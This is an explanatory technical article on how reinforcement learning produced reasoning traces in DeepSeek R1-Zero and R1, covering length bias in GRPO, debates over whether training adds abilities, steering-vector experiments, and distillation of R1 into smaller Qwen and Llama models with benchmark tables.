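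The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this change an "aha moment" and presents it as a sign that the model was developing by itself. But a higher length limit could explain part of it. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. A model with more room can reconsider its work more often, and it's impossible to tell from the word counts alone whether the spike came from the extra room or from a new way of reasoning.

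Training also produced some habits that DeepSeek did not want. For example, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a trace, which did not lower its reward as long as the answer was right. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. It saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and concluded that the method needs a large base model. Even at 32 billion parameters, distillation from R1 worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

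However, size can't explain everything. DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. What a base model has learned before reinforcement learning seems to matter at least as much as its size.

### Why the traces get longer

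The simplest explanation for the growth in length is that longer attempts succeed more often on hard problems, so training reinforces them. The algorithm itself can also lengthen traces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write GRPO out token by token and find that it divides an attempt's total contribution to the training update by the attempt's length.

Suppose two wrong attempts each have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short attempt a push of −0.00058 and each token of the long one a push of only −0.000058. Long wrong attempts are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. Among correct attempts, short ones get the largest reward per token. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another distortion by giving extra weight to questions that the model almost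 always or almost never solves.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each version on problems from MATH. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO they leveled off. On the test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers without a loss of accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also includes experiments that used Dr. GRPO to train on only the correct or only the wrong attempts, and they showed the same performance trends as before.

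Some of the growth in length is useful and some is an artifact. It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth was an artifact, since the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a unit and shows no division by length. The evidence is clearer for the replications. Liu and colleagues found a similar division in all five public PPO programs they examined, including some that other groups had used to reproduce R1-Zero's results.

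Reinforcement learning can also shorten traces. Pardinas and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model with a penalty for attempts that came close to the length limit. For correct attempts, they multiplied the penalty by the share of attempts in the group that were correct. If only one attempt in eight solved the problem, that attempt received an eighth of the usual penalty, so the model could still write at length on hard problems. The trained model scored higher than the original on AIME 2025, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, with traces 30 to 50% shorter. Unlike R1-Zero, it had already learned from example traces before reinforcement learning began, so its traces had more length to cut.

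### What the base model could already do

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates the checking and backtracking or brings out what the base model had already learned from human text. DeepSeek's account supports both readings. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the model developed its strategies autonomously. The supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, says that the pretraining data contained so much mathematics and code that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

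Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. These answers are very unlikely to include traces from o1, because the data ended in July 2024 and o1 came out in September. The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment also used a model older than o1, dating from August 2024. So the base models probably weren't copying an earlier reasoning model. They may still have learned to check and backtrack from people, for instance from worked solutions and discussions online.

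Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH problems, using R1-Zero's template, and searched its responses for reflection with a list of keywords and a language model. The base model already reflected fairly often. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, although its reflections did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning thus amplified a behavior the base model already had. DeepSeek's word counts are compatible with this, since a five- to sevenfold rise means the starting count was above zero.

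Base models can also look weaker than they are, which inflates the apparent gain from training. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 7.9% with R1-Zero's template and 33.1% with the bare question. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought it to around 40% with either prompt. Most of the roughly 32-point gain from 7.9% therefore only repairs damage done by the template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models had seen questions joined to their answers in pretraining, which would explain why they need no template.

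### The Countdown experiments

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of what a model needs before reinforcement learning, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. Both started with low scores. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with PPO instead of GRPO, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

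Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and the model began to verify and backtrack more. Llama did little of either throughout training. Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviors, and even before training, Qwen used all four more often than Llama did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generally used them more than the much smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

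To test whether these behaviors caused the difference, the researchers added them to Llama before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming. Some sets of solutions contained all four behaviors, and others contained backtracking alone or with one other. After priming with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. When the priming contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the use of subgoals and backward chaining.

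Two controls tested whether the extra length was enough. One set of solutions had an empty chain of thought, and the other had meaningless placeholder tokens matching the length of the real solutions. With either set, Llama ended at about 30 to 35%, roughly the same as without priming. Another set contained only solutions with wrong answers that still showed the right behaviors, and it worked as well as the set with correct solutions. Llama evidently needed a way of searching for answers, and the answers themselves could come from its own attempts.

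Priming used solutions to the same puzzle used to test the models, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general data. They continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected to contain more of the four behaviors, and this version also kept up with Qwen in reinforcement learning on Countdown. Liu and colleagues found something similar with the same Llama model on ordinary mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning helped only a little until they gave the model further pretraining on mathematical text.

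These are small models, and Countdown rewards trial and error more than most tasks do. Still, the experiments change one thing at a time, so they give good evidence that a model's starting habits determine much of what reinforcement learning can achieve. The results also fit how the algorithm works, since it can reinforce backtracking only if backtracking appears in some successful attempt.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

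A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning adds no ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

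In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They conclude that training makes the model find solutions more reliably, but only those the base model could already produce, and that the model loses some of these during training.

To check whether lucky guesses explained this result, the researchers read the traces for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the code results, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind, so a loss of randomness is only part of the explanation.

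They then measured how surprising the base model found the trained model's traces, using perplexity,

$$\Big(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\Big)^{-1/T},$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_T$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the $T$ tokens of a text. Perplexity is low when those probabilities are high. The trained model's traces were about as unsurprising to the base model as the more probable of its own. This suggests that the base model could have written them, but the analysis covered only two AIME problems, with 16 traces from each model. A model distilled from R1 behaved differently and stayed above its base model at every number of attempts.

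Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 tends to fall but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, its pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p = 1/8$, pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is only about $10^{-15}$ below 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model writes and worsens its performance on other problems. Most updates in standard training come from problems of this kind.

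In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the same run, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved at least once.

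Chen and colleagues also trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, so they gave every wrong attempt a fixed negative reward, which shifts probability from that attempt to alternatives. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A refined method, which weights each problem by how much it could still add, reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, versus 53.3% for the base model. On three other benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model.

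This is good evidence that the losses Yue and colleagues found are avoidable. The evidence for new abilities is weaker. Ten points on AIME are three problems out of 30. A problem that the base model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may only have been unlikely to be solved.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is right, and hurts when the right answer occurs but is not the most common. A plausible reason is that rare answers are seldom sampled, so they seldom earn a reward. An answer that the model gives 2% of the time turns up in only 15% of groups of eight attempts, and meanwhile training on other problems makes the model favor its usual choices more. Repeated attempts are most valuable on these problems,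 so the loss matters to anyone who plans to run a model many times and check the results.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore let a model complete solutions that the base model almost never would. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

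Researchers still disagree about how far such gains extend. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned progression of training tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Well inside that limit, training mostly selects among solutions the model can already produce, and near it new behavior may appear. If the base model never produces a correct answer, the standard algorithms have nothing to reinforce. Most experiments on both sides used short training runs and models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result.

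### Steering the behavior from inside the model

Counting successes shows which problems a model can solve, but not how it solves them. Other work changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used small models distilled from R1. GPT-4o marked the passages in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behavior, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity at those passages and subtracted its overall average. The difference is a list of numbers called a steering vector.

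They then added or subtracted the vector in the model's activity as it worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made the model abandon its approach more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Expressed uncertainty could be raised or lowered in the same way. A fairly simple internal signal therefore controls how often these models backtrack. Because the models had learned from R1's traces, the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning creates such a signal.

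A second study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a base model can reason like its trained version if something else controls when it uses each behavior. The researchers sorted the sentences in each trained model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning and found a steering vector in the base model for each kind. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, the program identified the kind of reasoning the trained model was using and applied the matching vector.

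This combination closed about 76% of the gap between base and trained model on mathematics problems for four models trained only by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for four models distilled from R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones.

The fairest comparison is between the two largest pairs, because the smaller distilled models scored much higher than the smaller models trained by reinforcement learning and so left a different gap to close. The 32-billion-parameter pairs started from the same base model and ended at similar scores:

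| Training of the 32B model | Base model on MATH-500 | Base model with steering | Trained model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation from R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

The difference remains there, though it is smaller than the averages suggest. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the program steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Replacing the real vectors with random ones made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of reasoning at random closed only 20 to 28% of the gap, so the content of the vectors matters.

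The steered model still depended heavily on the trained model, which determined where to intervene and whose preferred tokens had been used to find the vectors. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models might reflect a weakness in their method for finding vectors. All models were limited to 2,048 tokens per problem, a fraction of what R1 uses on hard mathematics. In a narrower case, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model produced without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

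## How DeepSeek turned traces into training data for smaller models

By the end of its training, R1-Zero solved most AIME problems, but it was a poor general assistant. Its traces were hard to read, and it often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek used the traces as raw material for a second model, R1. An unfinished version of R1 then wrote most of the dataset that trained six smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four steps:

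1. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero, on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces. The company calls this the cold start.
2. It trained the result by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had that model write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 other examples, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on all of them.
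4. It finished R1 with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The six smaller models learned only from the dataset in step 3.

### The cold-start set

DeepSeek collected thousands of varied reasoning problems and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times at temperature 1.0. A program kept the attempts with a correct final answer and a readable format. It checked math answers using SymPy, a software library that can recognize 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 as the same expression. DeepSeek used other rules to remove traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

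Next, people rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples, the model rewrote more traces in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also polished the text and translated traces into the language of the question.

R1-Zero had given only a bare result after its trace, so the set also needed explanations for the reader. In these examples, another model wrote the explanation that follows the trace. Its prompt, reproduced in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, contains the question and the trace and instructs the model to write a clear solution without solving the problem independently or adding steps or conclusions that are not in the trace.

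For very easy questions such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek instead had DeepSeek-V3 write short traces, following examples in its prompt. In one example, the trace for 5 + 4 is three sentences long.

DeepSeek gathered 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Neither site publishes the test cases needed to check solutions, so DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used solutions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed mistakes in solutions known to be wrong.

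DeepSeek chose a conversational style for a commercial reason, saying that users find a trace more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person thinking in the first person. R1-Zero's traces usually used "we" or no first-person pronouns, while R1's more often use "I". DeepSeek also preferred traces that start with understanding the problem and then include reflection and verification.

DeepSeek warns that this human style of reasoning "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". It attributes the vivid reasoning patterns mainly to its own engineering and says they do not show human-like intelligence. The warning also applies to any student model trained on such text. DeepSeek concedes, too, that a human style may limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw traces.

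The scores after each step show what the new style changed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
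| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek attributes the low AIME score after the cold start to the small dataset. But this model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not R1-Zero, and V3-Base scored 15.6% at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand traces therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero needed 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning to reach. Part of the gain from the traces may come from learning the expected format.

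The finished R1 still scored four points below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, and it scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. The readable style may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

### A reward for keeping to one language

The cold start did not stop the model from mixing languages once reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek therefore added a third reward to the ones for accuracy and format:

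$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}.$$

A trace of 1,000 words with 100 in the wrong language gets a language reward of 0.9 instead of 1. This difference is small compared with the accuracy reward, but it can have a large effect because GRPO, the training algorithm, compares attempts at the same problem and divides by the spread of their rewards. Suppose the model solves a problem in all four of its attempts, and three traces get a language reward of 1 while the fourth gets 0.9. The advantages are then 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth, so training discourages the mixed-language trace as strongly as it would discourage a single wrong answer among four. On problems that the model always solves, accuracy provides no signal, so the model learns mainly from the language reward.

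DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on its 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The traces' language consistency declined steadily over about 5,000 steps without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and the score on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because people prefer traces they can read.

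### The 800,000 examples

The model from step 2 then wrote several solutions to each problem in a large collection, and DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions. This is the same rejection sampling as in *STaR*, but on a far larger scale and with much longer traces. Researchers have since trained student models on wrong or corrupted traces to test how much checking for correctness matters.

Reinforcement learning had used only problems that a simple program could grade. For this dataset, DeepSeek also included questions that DeepSeek-V3 graded by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples.

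The other 200,000 cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, along with some software engineering. DeepSeek reused some of DeepSeek-V3's training data. For some of these tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before the answer, so not every trace in the dataset comes from a model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. For a message such as "hello", it included no trace. One published example is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". Its trace includes ideas for an underwater setting, a comparison of two rhyme schemes and a plan for a twist.

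DeepSeek reports the number of examples and their average length for each domain. Multiplying the two gives the total number of tokens.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 billion | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 billion | 36% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 billion | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 billion | 1% |
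| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 billion | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 billion | 100% |

Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples but 92% of the tokens. General tasks make up 22% of the examples but 6% of the tokens, so a student model spends most of its training predicting long technical traces. Nearly all the examples are single exchanges, and DeepSeek notes that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

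The data was cheap to produce once the model existed. DeepSeek says producing it took 5,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). At its assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $10,000, or just over one cent per example. The figure doesn't include the work of the people who checked the data.

DeepSeek describes the smaller models as distilled from R1, with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Strictly, their training data came from the unfinished model in step 2, and many of the general examples came from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained R1 itself in step 3, on the same dataset as the smaller models.

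### How a student learns from a trace

DeepSeek trained the students by supervised fine-tuning, which lowers their cross-entropy loss on the target text. Each token of the trace and of the answer after it adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to that token.

Suppose the teacher has just written "n = 12" and continues with a full stop, the word "Wait" and a comma:

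| Target token | Student's probability | Loss | Share of loss | Upward push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 | 22% | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 2.30 | 74% | 0.9 |
| , | 0.9 | 0.11 | 3% | 0.1 |
| Total | | 3.10 | | |

"Wait", the one token that the student did not expect, accounts for about three quarters of the loss. The last column, $1-p$, shows how strongly the update raises the score behind each token's probability, and it is also largest for "Wait". If training raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, the total loss falls from 3.10 to 1.49.

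The student therefore learns most where the teacher's text differs from what the student would have written. Some of these differences are decisions that lead to the solution and others are only habits of style, but the loss is computed the same way for both.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Distillation with a cross-entropy loss does not have this requirement because every update includes a correct response, so the student can learn even from problems it almost never solves. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gives this as a reason why distillation works better for weak models. However, the student trains only on text written by another model, so it never practices continuing from its own mistakes. One way to address this is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

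DeepSeek trained each student for two or three passes over the dataset. Texts could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and every update used a batch of 64. If each batch held 64 separate examples, one pass took about 12,600 updates. Smaller models were trained with a higher initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The rate for the smallest student was five times the rate for the largest.

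DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models. It wrote that doing so could substantially improve them, but it wanted to demonstrate distillation and left that work to others. The smaller models also did not go through the last step of R1's training, which included a reward for harmless answers, and this omission is relevant to their safety.

### The six students

DeepSeek started from four Qwen models made by Alibaba and two Llama models made by Meta. The two smallest Qwen models were specialized for mathematics, and the largest Llama had already been trained to follow instructions. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3-Base after step 3, because it was trained on the same data, and GPT-4o for comparison. Each majority vote uses 64 answers to the same problem.

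| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
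| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 86.7% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | 78.1% | – | 95.4% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, not distilled | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

DeepSeek highlights that the smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics, which it did by a wide margin on AIME. But neither of those models writes long traces. The student also earned a higher Codeforces rating than either, but it scored far below both on LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. Its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

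The 32-billion-parameter student came within about one point of the larger student, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on MATH-500 but was nine points behind on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge of science. A likely explanation is that students learn a way of working from traces more easily than they learn facts. The dataset was also heavily weighted towards mathematics, with only about 10,000 science examples.

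The student based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME, close to the 74.0% scored by the model that generated the traces. DeepSeek-V3-Base outscored that model after training on the model's output. This was possible because the dataset contained only correct attempts, which made the training targets more accurate than the generating model's average attempt.

Majority voting helped the smaller students most. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, the same result as the 32-billion-parameter model. The right answer was already its most common one for most AIME problems, even though only a little more than half of its attempts were correct. Reinforcement learning can reduce this unreliability because the model succeeds often enough to receive rewards.

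### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could match distillation in a small model. It trained Qwen2.5-32B this way for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, then compared the result with the distilled version of the same base model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
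|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation produced better results than reinforcement learning on every test. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. It added that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

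The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, and training R1 took another 41,000. DeepSeek estimates the total cost, including the dataset, at $294,000, which doesn't cover training DeepSeek-V3-Base. It gives no separate figure for the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model. A company with no teacher would have to build or find one before it could distill anything, but once the teacher exists, its cost can be spread over any number of students. DeepSeek's license allows others to train models on R1's output, so for them the teacher was nearly free.

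The model trained by reinforcement learning also began without example traces, as R1-Zero had, although DeepSeek had found such a cold start useful for R1. The amount of training material probably differed too. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems among its reinforcement learning data, while the distillation set had 395,000 mathematics examples, some of which may share a problem. The experiment shows that training on a large supply of traces from a much stronger model beats reinforcement learning from scratch, but not which method would produce a better model from the same problems.

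Other results suggest that the size of distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's averages over the four tests, 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning, with figures from the French company Mistral. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 after distillation from a larger Mistral model and 58.91 after reinforcement learning alone. Distillation therefore led by about 13 points in DeepSeek's results and by less than two in Mistral's. The averages come from different sets of tests, so only the gaps are worth comparing, and only roughly, but the difference between them is still large.

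In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning using the same questions for both, which removed one of the main differences between them. They were studying how companies might stop competitors from copying their models, and first needed to know how a competitor would train. For most students, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K and MATH-500, reinforcement learning beat distillation for every student except a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics.

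This is the opposite of DeepSeek's result, but the teacher here was far weaker than DeepSeek's, and the tests were much easier than AIME. A 3-billion-parameter student has less to gain from a 14-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 671 billion. Reinforcement learning also has plenty of successful attempts to reinforce when the problems are easy. The two studies are consistent if distillation helps most when the teacher can solve problems that the student almost never solves alone.

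### A newer teacher

In May 2025, DeepSeek updated R1 and used the new version's traces to train another smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a copy of DeepSeek's description of the updated R1, reports that R1's AIME 2025 score rose from 70.0% to 87.5%, while its average trace length on that exam rose from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question.

The student scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, ten points above Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-8B and level with Qwen3-235B, a model almost 30 times as large. On AIME 2025 it scored 76.3%, nine points above Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but five below the larger model. On GPQA Diamond it scored 61.1%, slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and ten points below the larger model. As with the first students, the gains in mathematics did not extend to science knowledge.

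Alibaba had also trained Qwen3-8B by distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, so this comparison is between two teachers' data. The improvement over the first students is even harder to interpret. Scores for 8-billion-parameter students on AIME 2024 rose from 50.4% to 86.0% within a few months, but both the teacher and the base model had changed. AIME 2024 had also been public for over a year, so its problems had more opportunity to enter the training data of newer base models.

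### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's advice to distill small models has held up well where a much stronger teacher is available. But several groups have since shown that a distilled model of moderate size can still gain a great deal from reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, took DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen students and trained them further at the chip company Nvidia. They started with mathematics alone:

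| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student | 55.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 7B student after reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| 14B student | 69.7% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| 14B student after reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 67.4% | 58.9% |

On AIME 2024, the improved 7-billion-parameter model almost matched the distilled model twice its size. The improved 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model and came close to R1. Code scores also rose, although this stage of training included no programming problems. Later training on code raised code scores further and had little effect on math scores.

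By contrast, a 14-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned only on mathematics traces scored 63.0% on AIME 2025 but just 19.3% on LiveCodeBench. Training on traces from a single subject can evidently leave a model weak in others. DeepSeek avoided this by mixing subjects in its dataset. In Nvidia's experiment, the student models had already learned from that mixture, and reinforcement learning on mathematics didn't undo what they had learned.

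After distillation, Chen and colleagues trained on about 49,000 mathematics problems, using R1, the large teacher model, to select them. R1 attempted each problem up to eight times, and they kept only those where its most common answer was correct, because many of the others turned out to have unclear wording or errors. They also dropped problems that R1 solved in fewer than 2,000 tokens. During training they raised the length limit in stages from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Starting directly at 16,000 or 24,000 gave worse results. In the later stages they removed problems that the model being trained solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts.

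Chen and colleagues also found that the trained models solved more problems even with 64 to 1,024 attempts each. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning added new abilities. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, base models overtook their trained versions. A distilled model may be a better starting point because it already has more ways of solving problems that training can reinforce.

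Starting reinforcement learning from a better distilled model also leads to a better final model. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning and problems to a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned more from distillation than DeepSeek's had. The resulting model had the highest accuracy among models of about that size on AIME 2025 and a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

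Javaheri and colleagues combined distillation with reinforcement learning in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the combination beat either method alone. Their explanation is that distillation mainly raised the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning mainly raised accuracy in a single attempt.

Suppose, for example, that a teacher solves a type of problem by algebra 90% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time. A student that chooses geometry only 0.1% of the time has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on the choice of method, compared with 0.33 if it copies the teacher's proportions. Distillation therefore pushes the student to use geometry as often as the teacher does, even if it usually fails to complete the argument. This makes single attempts less reliable but adds a method that may work where algebra fails. Reinforcement learning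 then favors whichever method the student can complete.

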